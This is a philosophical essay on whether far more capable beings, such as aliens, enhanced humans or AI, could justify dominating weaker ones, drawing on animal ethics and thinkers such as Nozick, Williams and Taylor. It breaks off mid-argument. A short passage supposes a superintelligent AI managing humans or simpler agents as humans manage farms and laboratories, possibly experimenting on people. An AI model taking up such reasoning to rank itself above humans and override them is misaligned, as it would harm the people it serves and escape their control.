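# Must Powerful Non-Human Agents Justify Their Dominance over Weaker Beings?

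## The question and its terms

Moral philosophers have long asked what, if anything, entitles humans to the power they hold over other animals. One way to examine the question is to imagine humans as the weaker party. Suppose visitors come to Earth who exceed humans in reasoning, planning and technical skill by as much as humans exceed pigs, and they take charge. They decide where people live, what they eat, whether they breed, and which people to move, keep or kill. Nobody can stop them. We can then ask what, if anything, entitles the visitors to this power over humans.

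Writers have told the story in several ways. In Milan Kundera's version, from his 1984 novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, God tells a visitor from another planet to have dominion over the creatures of all other stars. A man pulling a Martian's cart or being roasted on a spit may then remember the veal cutlets he used to slice and belatedly apologise to the cow. The Marginalian's *Milan Kundera on Animal Rights and What True Human Goodness Really Means* (2023) reprints the passage. Stairs (2008), a philosopher answering a reader's question about zoos, wrote that if it would be wrong for beings as far above humans as humans are above three-toed sloths to exploit people, that at least raises a question about putting sloths in zoos.

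### The scale of human dominance

The relation in these stories already exists, with humans on the other side of it. Call it dominance: one group holds, and uses, decisive power over what happens to another. (Political theorists in the republican tradition keep the neighbouring word "domination" for being subject to a power one cannot check, even a power that someone uses kindly.)

Farming gives the plainest measure of human dominance over animals. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, roughly eleven for every living human and about 1.85 percent more than in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The vast majority were chickens, followed by ducks and pigs. The true number of deaths is higher. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered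 for meat every year* points out that such figures leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills. They also leave out fish, which governments record by weight. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, converted the tonnages into individuals and estimated an average catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year for 2000 to 2019.

Eating animals is only one part of dominance. In *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*, Southan imagines alien invaders who are vegans. They do not raise humans for food, and only aliens who cannot stay healthy on plants may eat one. But they take all the grain and vegetables, knock down the cities to build their own, fence people out, and poison those who come back for food. Humanity starves as a foreseen side effect. Southan is arguing against vegans who think that giving up animal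 products would end the injustice, but his story also shows how much aliens could harm humans without having any use for them.

Something like this has happened to wild mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The wild share of the total had dropped to around 5 percent by 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

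### Explaining dominance and justifying it

Southan observes that animal rights campaigners and people who think humans are exceptional can agree that humankind is the most powerful animal force on the planet. They disagree about whether anything entitles humans to that power, and even a complete account of how humans gained it does not settle that question.

Philosophers usually mark the difference as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) does, by separating normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent acts on. A third group of reasons explains an action but neither counts in its favour nor motivates the agent. The entry gives the example of a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor might bring in the same tax because her husband's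 company sells low-sugar drinks. His profits would then be her reason and would explain what she did, but they would not count in favour of the tax.

The visitors' ships and weapons explain how they won, and a wish for farmland may have motivated them. But to justify their rule, they need a reason that supports it and is strong enough to defeat whatever counts against it. Having some reason in favour is not enough, because one is nearly always easy to find. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, for example, but telling it may still be wrong if it will humiliate someone in the room. The visitors will presumably gain from ruling the Earth, as humans gain from bacon. Those gains are real, but the dispute is about whether they are a strong enough reason.

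Kundera's passage contains both kinds of account. His remark that humans take the right to kill a cow for granted because they stand at the top of the hierarchy is an explanation, and it would fit the visitors equally well. The story in Genesis, in which God grants humans dominion over the other creatures, is an attempt at justification because it appeals to a grant from an authority. Kundera doubts the story, noting that a man wrote Genesis, not a horse, and he suspects that humans invented God to sanctify a dominion they had already usurped. Even if he is right, this explains why people believe in the grant but doesn't show that human dominance lacks every other justification.

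### Four claims in one word

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "superior". Ryder (2020), in *Speciesism*, describes a widely held belief that the human species is inherently superior to others "and so has rights or privileges" that other sentient animals lack. A great deal happens in that "and so". Someone who calls the visitors superior to humans may mean any of four things:

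1. The visitors are more capable than humans.
2. The visitors matter more than humans.
3. The visitors may favour themselves over humans.
4. The visitors may rule humans, or use them.

None of these entails the next. Suppose two children, Ada and Ben, are ill in the same hospital, which is short of medicine. Ada is much cleverer than Ben, but it does not follow that her recovery matters more than his. A doctor who gave her priority because she is cleverer would have to explain why cleverness is relevant to who gets treated first.

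Suppose the doctor somehow managed this, and Ada's interests did count double. Then everyone, including Ben's father, ought to count them double, but it would not follow that Ada's mother may count them triple. Permission to favour one's own is permission to give their interests more weight than their importance warrants, so it needs a separate justification. Most people think Ada's mother has one. But she has it because she is Ada's mother, so Ben's father has the same permission with respect to Ben, however the two children score on a test.

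The permission is also much too narrow to support the fourth claim. Ada's mother may spend her savings on Ada's treatment and leave Ben's treatment to others, but she may not have one of Ben's kidneys removed for Ada, even if Ada needs it more, or take control of Ben's life.

It is also possible to rule a being without using it, or to use it without ruling it. Parents rule a seven-year-old, overriding her wishes about bedtime and vaccination, and most people think she matters exactly as much as they do. A hunter uses a deer whose life he has never governed. Visitors who managed human affairs for the good of humans would need a different defence from visitors who farmed humans.

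No claim entails the next, so each step needs a further premise, but the later claims may still be true. On the first step, Schwitzgebel observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people do not ordinarily give more moral consideration to those who are more rational or more productive at work. He leaves open whether a being with vastly more of the relevant capacity would differ from humans in kind. Visitors might also skip a step by admitting that humans matter as much as they do while still claiming a right to put their own side first.

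### Moral status

The second claim is about moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it counts morally, at least a little, for its own sake. A painting may be well worth protecting, but for the sake of the people who enjoy it rather than its own. Kant held a similar view of animals. In lectures quoted in the same encyclopedia's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he held that a man who shoots his worn-out dog fails in no duty to the dog, and that the act is wrong because cruelty to animals hardens people towards one another. On that view nobody can wrong a dog, because a dog has no moral status.

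The philosopher Robert Nozick tests this thought in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks whether it would be perfectly all right to snap your fingers to music if, by some strange causal connection, this would kill 10,000 contented cows that belong to nobody. Most readers will think not. Nozick doubts that the reason is the danger of becoming brutal towards people, because anyone who keeps the line between cows and people clearly in mind should run no such danger. The remaining explanation is that the cows themselves matter.

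Many philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, with the highest, "full" moral status, being the one people ordinarily ascribe to every human adult and child. Two features of moral status bear on the visitors. First, it gives reasons to every moral agent, and the encyclopedia explicitly includes an "intelligent Martian". So if humans have moral status, visitors capable of moral thought have reason to respect it, wherever they come from. Second, moral status is separate from the special reasons that arise between particular beings. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than a stranger's, because he owes his own child something extra, but the two children have the same status. Likewise, the visitors' loyalty to one another, however deep, would not be evidence that they matter more.

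### Side constraints

Beings that matter can still lose out when someone adds up harms and benefits. A side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to a being, even when crossing the limit would produce more good overall. Nozick thought people have rights of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the standard illustration: A can prevent a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, B, who threatens nobody. Fewer people would die if A killed B, but on Nozick's view A still may not do it, because B is not a resource to be used for a better overall outcome, even when doing so would mean fewer murders.

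Utilitarians disagree. They hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, so they reject any basic limit of this kind, whether the victim is a person or a pig. Many other people seem to want the limit for humans only, a position Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows humans to sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to others exceeds the animal's loss, but forbids sacrificing a person for others' benefit, or allows it only under far more stringent conditions. Nozick thought even this protected animals too little, and that the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat does not justify killing for it. He asked of animals, "What entitles us to use them at all?" People ruled by the visitors would want to ask them the same question about humans, and would care a great deal whether the visitors recognised side constraints or considered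 only total welfare.

### Speciesism

The third claim is that a group may favour its own. Favouring one's own species is called "speciesism", a term that Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined in 1970 as a parallel with racism. He used it in a leaflet that he passed around the city, as Hopster (2022) relates in *Science and Speciesism*. The philosopher Peter Singer adopted the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

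Singer defines speciesism as a prejudice, which makes it unjustified by definition. Whether favouring one's own species can ever be justified is one of the open questions here, so it also helps to have a neutral definition, in which speciesism means giving a being more or less weight because of its species. Critics use the word for a bias, but under the neutral definition defenders can argue that the practice is not one.

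A speciesist in the strict sense thinks that humans matter more simply because of their species. Someone who thinks that humans matter more because they can reason is appealing to a capacity, and would have to extend the same regard to a reasoning Martian. Opposing speciesism does not require treating all animals alike. Singer asks for equal consideration of like interests, and a dog, as Hopster notes, has no interest in voting. It does have an interest in not being in pain, and on Singer's principle its pain counts for as much as equal pain in a human.

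Singer has used an alien to make students notice the assumption. In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017), he reports asking them whether scientists may kill and dissect E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for extremely interesting research. They unanimously say no, and so concede that moral concern extends beyond *Homo sapiens*. But E.T. is at the mercy of humans. Aliens with power over humans could also be speciesists and discount human pain because it is human.

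### Who the visitors might be

The powerful beings in this literature are mostly aliens. Kretz (2015), in *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion*, imagines humans living under aliens who do not need to eat them, and Nozick and Bernard Williams also wrote about extraterrestrials. Other authors discuss enhanced humans or artificial minds; Schwitzgebel considers both. The oldest candidate is God, whom believers take to exceed humans in every respect and to rule them by right.

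The argument is much the same for all of them because it depends on the gap in ability, who holds the power, and what humans are owed. The stronger party's origin rarely matters. However, enhanced humans might count as members of the same species, which complicates any appeal to species loyalty. Artificial minds might copy themselves, divide and merge. Schwitzgebel points out that a rule giving each person equal weight would then have no clear answer, since nobody could say how many persons there are.

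God differs in having made the beings he rules, which may seem to give him a right to them, but a case of Nozick's counts against this. A couple who already have their permitted number of children propose to have one more and kill it at the age of three, arguing that it would otherwise never have lived. Nozick replies that once a person exists, he has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. Nozick thinks animals may have such claims too, though perhaps weaker ones, which is a problem for anyone who defends pig farming by saying that the pigs would not otherwise exist.

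Some defenders of dominance, whether by humans or other beings, argue that greater capacities bring higher moral status. Others argue that superior beings have more intrinsic value or matter more to the universe, or that better judgement or good intentions give a right to rule. Still others reject the demand for a justification, arguing that no creature has to justify pursuing its own survival, or that loyalty to one's own species is reason enough. Only non-human agents could refuse on the further ground that their minds are so unlike human ones that they might have no reason to answer.

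## Why a claim of superiority needs a reason

Suppose humans object to the visitors' rule, and the visitors answer only that they are superior. Whether that is a poor answer depends on who has the burden of proof. If power over others is permissible until somebody shows otherwise, neither the visitors nor pig farmers have to justify theirs.

### The presumption of equality

The usual starting point is an example from "Equality", a 1956 paper by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Someone who divides a cake equally among ten people does not have to defend the division, but anyone who divides it differently needs a special reason. Berlin (1961), in *Aristotelian Society Synopses II*, stated the position behind the example, that only inequality needs justification, which philosophers call the presumption of equality.

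Berlin shared the preference for equal slices but doubted that reason alone could support it. In a radio interview, *Equality, Liberty and Variety* (1974), he pointed out that a rule sending all red-haired men to prison would still be a rule, and would treat everyone under it alike. He could also imagine a romantic who found equal slices dull and preferred a world where you might get the whole cake one day and none the next. Berlin thought that people want equality for its own sake, as they want love or art, and that nobody can justify it further. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, a critic of egalitarianism, similarly observes that good is self-evidently better than bad, but equal is not self-evidently better than unequal. If they are right, visitors who don't value equality have made no logical mistake.

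A more modest principle goes back to Aristotle. As *Equality, Moral and Social* explains it, people who are equal in every relevant respect should be treated the same, and people who differ in relevant respects should be treated in proportion to the difference. Applying the principle therefore depends on which respects count as relevant. Williams (2005), in *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, considers a version without the word "relevant", which requires only some general reason for every difference in treatment. He thought this far too weak, since a government that treated black people worse just because they were black would satisfy it.

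Williams compared such a government to a Caligula who executes everyone with three Rs in their name. He thought this was a pure assertion of will, not an unusual moral principle. As evidence, he noted that racists hardly ever rest their case on colour. They say that black people are stupid or irresponsible, which would at least be the right sort of consideration if it were true. He wrote that the Nazi anthropologists who built theories of Aryan superiority were paying, "in very poor coin, the homage of irrationality to reason".

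In a later essay, *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that people who discriminate may go a long time without explaining themselves to like-minded companions. When their victims, outsiders, or their own doubts force them to explain, they claim that the people they mistreat are weak in mind or character. On this account, a claim of superiority is already an attempt to give a reason, so it is fair to ask whether the reason is any good.

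### Beings of different kinds

Berlin's cake example works because the claimants are alike. In the interview he described seven children about whom you know only that they are children and like cake. Few people feel obliged to explain why a dog gets no slice. The presumption of equality seems to apply within a group whose members we already think have equal claims. Assuming from the start that pigs do or do not belong to that group would settle the dispute without an argument.

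We can avoid this problem by starting from what happens to the pig rather than from its rank. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, begins by noting that people kill animals for food, confine them and use them in painful experiments, but would think it wrong to do the same to humans. She asks what difference between humans and animals could justify this. Williams's account of relevance leads to the same question, although he was writing only about people. He argued that the capacities to feel pain and affection give rise to moral claims, and that rulers who ignore these claims are overlooking the capacities. But pigs feel pain too. Anyone who thinks a human's pain is a reason not to cause it has to explain why a pig's pain is a much weaker reason, or none. Similarly, a visitor who minds pain in other visitors has to explain why pain in humans matters much less, or not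 at all.

This suggests a smaller presumption than Berlin's, namely that hurting, confining or killing a being with moral status needs a reason, regardless of how others are treated. Harry Frankfurt argues in *Equality and Respect* that when some people have bad lives, the evil is that their lives are bad, and it doesn't depend on other people's lives being better. Likewise, if it is bad for a sow to live in a crate too narrow to turn round in, it would be just as bad for her if every human lived in one too.

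Someone who believes humans are superior can accept this smaller presumption, because it does not assume that pigs and humans are equal. But they may then offer human superiority as the reason it requires.

### Taylor's case against human superiority

The best-known attack on that reply comes from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) set out a theory covering every wild living thing, including plants, which he expanded in his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*. Taylor argued that a tree has a good of its own because a bulldozer that crushes its roots harms it, even though the tree has no desires or feelings. He said a being has "inherent worth" if every moral agent ought to take its good into account and value that good for the being's own sake. He thought that humans, wolves and oak trees all have inherent worth, and left open whether machines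 might have a good of their own.

Taylor says that people who call humans superior might be talking about merit or about inherent worth. Merits are good qualities, and we judge them by a standard. Humans reason better than other animals, but cheetahs run faster, eagles see further and monkeys climb better. Reasoning is worth more than climbing to humans because their way of life depends on it. But monkeys need to climb to survive, and being good at algebra would not make up for being unable to climb. Ranking monkeys below mathematicians judges them by the standards of a life they do not lead.

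Moral merit is no exception, even though only humans can act from duty. Moral standards don't apply to a being that cannot act morally, so a pig cannot fail to meet them and is not wicked or negligent.

Taylor compared the belief that humans have superior inherent worth to the belief in noble birth. In an aristocratic society, a duke counted for more than a blacksmith even if the blacksmith was wiser, braver and kinder. A list of human merits therefore cannot show that humans have greater inherent worth, and anyone who believes in that greater worth needs a separate argument. Taylor examined three traditional arguments for it.

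The Greek argument defines humans as rational animals, whose reason lets them govern their appetites and live a higher kind of life. Taylor answered that this describes a good life for humans. Other species can live well without reason, so they are not defective for lacking it. Descartes held that humans have an immaterial mind joined to a body, whereas animals are only bodies. Even if he was right, it is unclear why having an immaterial mind should make humans more valuable. The Great Chain of Being, which medieval Christians developed from classical sources, ranks everything God made in order of perfection, with angels above humans, and animals, plants and stones below. This ranking does at least explicitly place humans above animals in worth, but it gives people who doubt the theology no reason to accept it. It would also support a claim by visitors who resembled the angels to be superior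 to humans.

Taylor concluded that the belief in human superiority is a bias humans have in their own favour. The philosopher Louis Lombardi tried to justify the belief by proposing that beings with a wider range of capacities have greater inherent worth, and that humans have a wider range than animals or plants. In *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, Taylor (1984) replied that this explains how humans could have greater worth but gives no reason to believe that they do. He granted that humans have special capacities for abstract thought, moral judgement and art, but asked why more capacities should make a being's good more deserving. On his view, a being has inherent worth because its capacities work together towards a good of its own, and this is as true of an oak as of a human.

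Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, objects that Taylor reaches this result only because he recognises a single kind of moral value. Inherent worth might be just the minimum for counting morally, and Taylor has not ruled out other values that could make some beings count for more.

### From "not superior" to "equal"

Taylor then argued that since nobody has shown any species to rank above or below the rest, all species are equal in inherent worth. Schmidtz (1998), in *Are All Species Equal?*, denies that this follows. If nobody has weighed two parcels, nobody has shown that either is heavier, but that is no reason to think they weigh the same. Humans might be inferior to other species. More plausibly, Schmidtz thinks, the values of a human and an oak might be too different to compare, in which case they are not equal either. And if they can be compared,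 it would be quite a coincidence if every species had the same value.

Taylor has a partial defence, since, as Anderson notes, he offered his argument only as what a reasonable person would conclude from his premises, not as a strict deduction. People sharing a cake among strangers would sensibly cut equal slices. But that policy is for people who know nothing relevant about the claimants, and we know a good deal about other species. To Schmidtz, a chimpanzee's ability to feel, which a tree lacks, looks like a difference in kind, unlike a cheetah's advantage in speed over a chimpanzee. He adds that if all species were equal, killing a cow would be no worse than killing a potato.

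Taylor's kind of equality also gives the weaker party little protection. He allowed people who respect nature to harm wild animals and plants for the things most important to their civilisation, provided that every alternative would involve more wrongs. Anderson takes this to permit destroying a prairie dog town to build a library, if there is no better site. Visitors who stood to humans as humans stand to prairie dogs could likewise accept that humans have the same worth as themselves and still destroy a city such as Leeds to build a library.

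Schmidtz rejects equality between species, but he agrees with Anderson that showing one species to be superior does not easily justify its dominance over another. He also holds that deliberately killing a living thing without a good reason makes no sense and is at best the moral equivalent of vandalism. The weaker presumption that harm needs a reason therefore survives even if Taylor's argument for equality fails.

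### The opposite burden

Those who argue for animals may still bear some of the burden of proof. Schmidtz finds it more natural to ask what earns a being respect than what forfeits it, so he would ask anyone who says that other species command respect to show why. He thinks this can be shown for at least some species, and mentions experiments in which rhesus monkeys were extremely reluctant to get food in ways that would give monkeys in neighbouring cages an electric shock.

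*Slandering Speciesism*, a paper from about 2004, defends a much stronger presumption. It defines speciesism as the belief that being human is enough to give someone our moral status. Other beings could also qualify, and most people would accept the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals. The paper argues that what people think is evidence of what they ought to think, because a belief is more likely to be true the more widely people of similar competence share it. Nearly everyone believes that being human matters morally, so we should presume that it does until someone shows otherwise.

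Singer argued that if philosophers cannot justify speciesism after thirty years of trying, it probably has no justification. The paper replies that utilitarians like Singer have had two hundred years since Jeremy Bentham to justify their own basic principle. This reply is fair, because justifications have to stop somewhere and a belief can be reasonable even if nobody can derive it from a deeper one.

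However, the presumption is too narrow to justify human dominance. It applies to the belief that every human matters, which, according to the paper itself, is no reason to disregard animals. To presume that human dominance is justified, we would need a different popular belief, that humans may use animals roughly as they now do. Many people hold that belief too, but they all belong to the species that benefits. Webb, in *Putting Humans First Is Not Natural*, says that people absorb the belief in human superiority from religious doctrine, textbooks and advertising, and rarely question it. If so, its popularity is weak evidence, because few of the people who hold it have checked it for themselves.

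The visitors might agree unanimously that they are entitled to rule. The paper gives weight to numbers only among people of similar competence, and the visitors are far more competent than humans, so their consensus ought to outweigh the human one. Humans would presumably refuse to defer to it, since the visitors are judging their own case. But then humans should be equally suspicious of their own consensus about pigs.

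Elsewhere the paper offers a more promising rule about who bears the burden of proof. Its author says that animal rights campaigners may not force their views on others without showing that those others are being unreasonable, because "the onus is on those who would limit the liberty" of others and reduce their well-being. The visitors limit human liberty more than any vegan has proposed to, so under this rule they bear the burden. Pig farmers would bear it too if a sow's liberty and well-being count. The author doubts anyone has shown that they count enough to demand sacrifices from people, so the two sides still disagree about how much a sow's suffering matters.

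### Who can ask for the reason

People usually justify themselves to somebody. Williams remarks in *The Human Prejudice* that animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one. Oppressed groups of humans come of age when they speak for themselves rather than through reformers from the group that oppresses them. Animals will never do this, so humans "will always act as their trustees". Williams thought that the only question about animals is how we should treat them. He thought it would be a serious mistake to see intelligent visitors in the same way, because they could answer back. If such visitors ruled over humans, humans could likewise ask them for a justification.

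The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong on the idea of justifying oneself to others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A pig cannot reject a principle, but Scanlon considers, without insisting on it, a possible extension of the theory to animals in which a trustee rejects principles on their behalf. We would then ask what a trustee looking after the pig's interests could reasonably refuse to accept. In a 1982 essay, he had suggested that justification to a being makes sense if the being has a good of its own and a point of view, a condition that would include pigs but not tomato plants.

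In *The Right to Justification* (2012 in English), the German philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic right to demand reasons from those who exercise power over them. These reasons must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that the powerful may not claim privileges they deny to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. They also may not ignore the objections of anyone affected, which is the requirement of generality. Visitors who ruled humans for what the visitors considered the humans' own good would fail this test. But Forst bases the right on people's practice of giving and asking for reasons, so it does not extend to pigs in the same form.

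Pigs cannot ask us for reasons, as humans could ask the visitors, but this doesn't show that we owe no justification for what we do to pigs. Babies and some adults with severe brain damage cannot ask either, so someone else has to ask on their behalf, yet hardly anyone thinks that it takes less of a reason to hurt them.

The ability to ask matters in other ways. People who can speak can bargain, waive a right, or point out that their rulers have misunderstood what they want. *Slandering Speciesism* accepts extraterrestrials who can make claims and contracts as moral equals, but doubts that we must give civil rights to any ape until one can say and mean "I promise". The visitors could also wrong humans in a way that humans cannot wrong pigs, by understanding an objection and ignoring it.

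Beings that cannot speak depend on trustees, who may serve them badly. A court would look hard at a guardian who bought her ward's house at a discount. Humans are the trustees of pigs but also have an interest in eating them, so their justifications deserve at least as much suspicion as the guardian's, particularly since the pigs can't dispute them.

The visitors might deny that humans can meaningfully ask for reasons. Human arguments might sound like squealing to minds so far above ours, and some of the visitors' reasons might be beyond human understanding. But patients who know no biochemistry can understand why a surgeon wants to operate, and humans would certainly understand visitors who wanted farmland or meat. The visitors might also understand the human objection and still not care about it, but that is a separate problem.

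If the visitors owed humans a justification only because humans can ask for one, they could avoid owing it by raising a generation of humans without language. Williams discusses something similar among humans in *The Idea of Equality*. He says victims of extreme exploitation may come to see themselves just as their exploiters do, and so raise no objection. He concludes that respecting people requires trying to understand how they see their own lives, and that one also "may not suppress or destroy that consciousness".

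## The argument from humans and animals to humans and stronger beings

Suppose the visitors do offer humans a reason, and it is the one humans usually give for farming pigs: they are far more intelligent. Anyone who accepts this reason on the farm will find it awkward to reject when the visitors use it. The symmetry argument makes the difficulty general:

1. Some relation between humans and animals, such as being far more intelligent, justifies human dominance over animals.
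2. The visitors stand in the same relation to humans.
3. A relation that justifies dominance in one case justifies it wherever it holds.
4. So it justifies the visitors' dominance over humans.

Someone who accepts the second and third premises can argue in either direction. If they believe humans may farm pigs, they can concede that the visitors may farm humans. If they believe the visitors may not farm humans, they can conclude that superior intelligence doesn't entitle humans to farm pigs. Animal advocates want the second conclusion, but it removes only one justification for farming pigs, and a farmer may have another.

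The argument does not settle which of two conflicting views to give up. Suppose, in Nozick's example, that you love swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the only place where you can, and your swing will smash its skull. You take no pleasure in hurting the cow, and you could touch your toes instead, but that would be less fun. Nozick asked what principle would forbid the swing and still allow people to kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating them. He warned that consistency arguments "do not say, once a conflict is shown, which view to change". A reader who finds no such principle might decide that swinging the bat is all right.

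When two beliefs conflict, it is sensible to keep the one we have better grounds for. Most people are surer that stronger beings may not farm humans than that humans may farm pigs. But humans benefit from both beliefs, so their confidence in either is suspect. We can reduce the influence of self-interest by imagining a distant galaxy where one alien species farms another, whose members marry, write letters and dread the slaughterhouse. Humans have no stake in this, and most would presumably still condemn it, although they might only be siding with the species that resembles them.

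The comparison also appears in the debate about artificial intelligence. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an AI that came to relate to other systems as humans relate to animals might manage simpler agents as humans manage farms, pets and laboratory animals. This describes how a stronger agent might behave, whereas the symmetry argument concerns what would justify its behaviour. Such an agent need not be cruel. According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), the public and policymakers generally want to protect animals that may be sentient, but much less than they protect humans. A machine that had learned this attitude could experiment on people even if it cared about them.

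### Nozick's beings from another galaxy

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to humans as people usually think humans stand to animals, and whether they could then use humans for the greater total good. He described a view, which he called elitist and hierarchical, that arranges organisms on an ascending scale and gives each one of three moral statuses:

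- **Status 1:** nobody may sacrifice or harm the being for any other organism's sake.
- **Status 2:** others may sacrifice the being for those higher on the scale, but not for those at its own level.
- **Status 3:** others may sacrifice the being for those at its own level or higher.

People tend to place animals at status 3 and themselves at status 1. Nozick asked who would then have status 2 and suggested that we might. In that case, the rule against using people might only forbid using them for the sake of other people. Some religious believers already accept something like this, since they believe God may sacrifice people for his own purposes.

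He then imagined visitors who go through all the human stages of moral development in childhood. They say they then go through fourteen further stages, each necessary for entering the next, and that humans are too primitive to understand the later ones. They say their moral maturity lets them see that humans may be sacrificed for the visitors' well-being, or at least to preserve the visitors' higher capacities. They admit that they did not see this as children, when they were at the highest human level.

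These visitors are harder to dismiss than merely clever ones, because they claim to be better at ethics itself. Nozick replied that a sequence of stages may get worse after some point. People must pass through the rest of life to become senile, but that doesn't make senility a better stage. Still, he recognised that people who know they are fallible might lose some confidence in their own view if they met such authorities. Humans could reasonably be suspicious that the one insight the visitors cannot explain is so convenient for the visitors.

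Nozick's most troubling point is that if humans have status 2 but never meet a higher being, they are at the top in every situation they face, so it will seem as though nobody may sacrifice them for any purpose. The hierarchical theory therefore agrees with an absolute side constraint about every murder, enslavement and medical experiment in human history. The two theories disagree only when superior beings are involved. Those situations did not shape our moral views, so our views give us little evidence for choosing between the theories.

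Our firm conviction that people may not use one another therefore does little to help us decide whether visitors may use us. The disagreement also affects what humans may do. If an official chooses which citizens to send to the visitors' laboratories, she wrongs them according to the side-constraint theory, but the hierarchical theory allows that she may have done nothing wrong, even though sending them to a human laboratory would have been wrong.

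### Pigs at 5, humans at 50, visitors at 500

The principles behind these views are easier to compare if we assign arbitrary scores for reasoning ability: 5 for pigs, 50 for humans and 500 for visitors.

A relative-gap principle holds that a being may use another if its capacity is greater by a large enough margin. Suppose pigs score 5, humans 50 and visitors 500. If the required margin is tenfold, humans may use pigs and visitors may use humans. No other ratio would permit one and forbid the other, because humans exceed pigs by the same ratio as visitors exceed humans. Measuring the gap by subtraction is worse for humans, who are 45 points above pigs but 450 points below visitors.

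A tenfold margin also makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. Ordinary intelligence tests don't have one, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. If we added 100 to every score, humans would exceed pigs by a factor of only 1.4, and visitors would exceed humans by a factor of four. Anyone who relies on the size of the gap has to explain what they are measuring. This problem doesn't defeat the symmetry argument, since we can imagine visitors as far above us as we like.

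Another odd result is that your protection depends on who else exists. Suppose people enhance some of their descendants until they score 450. These descendants aren't allowed to use ordinary humans, because they score only nine times as high. If one more upgrade raises their score to 500, they are allowed to, even though the ordinary humans haven't changed.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams attributes to Nozick the following argument for vegetarianism. If humans may eat animals because animals are less smart, then visitors who are smarter than humans by the same degree may eat humans. (The passage that Williams's editor thinks he had in mind raises the question without drawing this conclusion.) Williams thinks this is at most an objection to one argument for eating meat, and he doubts that it succeeds. A meat-eater may be relying on "the absolute level of the animals' understanding" rather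 than on how far it falls below ours. On that view, people may eat pigs because pigs understand so little, however much anyone else understands.

Williams's meat-eater needs a threshold principle, which holds that no being, however superior, may use another whose capacities are above a fixed level. A threshold at 40 protects humans and visitors but not pigs, and humans remain protected when the visitors arrive. A threshold also helps to explain why humans are equals. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, describes a problem for this equality. Some people are more rational or more caring than others, which seems to undermine their equal status. An influential answer is that everyone above a sufficient level has the same status, whether they score 45 or 55.

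The example of aliens can even be used to argue for a threshold. Arneson (1999), in *What, if anything, renders all humans morally equal?*, sets out the idea that we would have to include aliens in our moral principles if they proved capable of rational, autonomous agency. This suggests that some intellectual capacity, which he calls X, entitles anyone who has it to be treated as an equal, and that humans, unlike animals, have it.

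The visitors may ask why the threshold is 40 and not 400. Humans cannot just reply that 400 would exclude them, since a trustee for the pigs could complain that 40 excludes pigs. Humans need to identify something important that appears between 5 and 50, and explain why nothing equally important appears between 50 and 500. Nozick doubted that intelligence could justify such a threshold. He asked why an IQ above some level should be a reason for special limits on how we treat a being, and whether still more intelligent beings would have to observe those limits when treating us.

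The exact position of the line is also a problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the objection that it seems arbitrary to give a moral status to one being and deny it to another with only slightly less of the relevant property. If the line were at 40, for example, a being that scored 41 would be safe and one that scored 39 would not, though the two hardly differ.

Current writing on AI has to deal with both problems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) bases personhood on two "moral powers", John Rawls's term for the capacities to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue a conception of the good. The paper uses humans as the standard because people now grant the standing of persons only to humans. It rejects sentience alone as the basis for full status because gaining the slightest sentience seems too small a change to make such a large difference in status. Visitors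 could likewise object that the difference between 39 and 41 is too small to matter so much. They could add that humans are a less obvious standard once the visitors have arrived.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) asks whether humans have already crossed the last threshold, so that everyone beyond it is a peer, or whether a superhuman AI might deserve more consideration than a human. In the scored example, the second possibility would add a line at 400 to the one at 40, giving pigs Nozick's status 3, humans status 2 and visitors status 1. Nothing that has happened on Earth could rule out the line at 400.

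### The argument from species overlap

Defenders of a threshold usually try to name a capacity that humans have and animals lack. The argument from species overlap tests any such proposal against the humans who lack the capacity. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. We may deny full moral consideration to beings that lack certain intellectual capacities.
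2. Some humans lack those capacities.
3. So we may deny full moral consideration to those humans.

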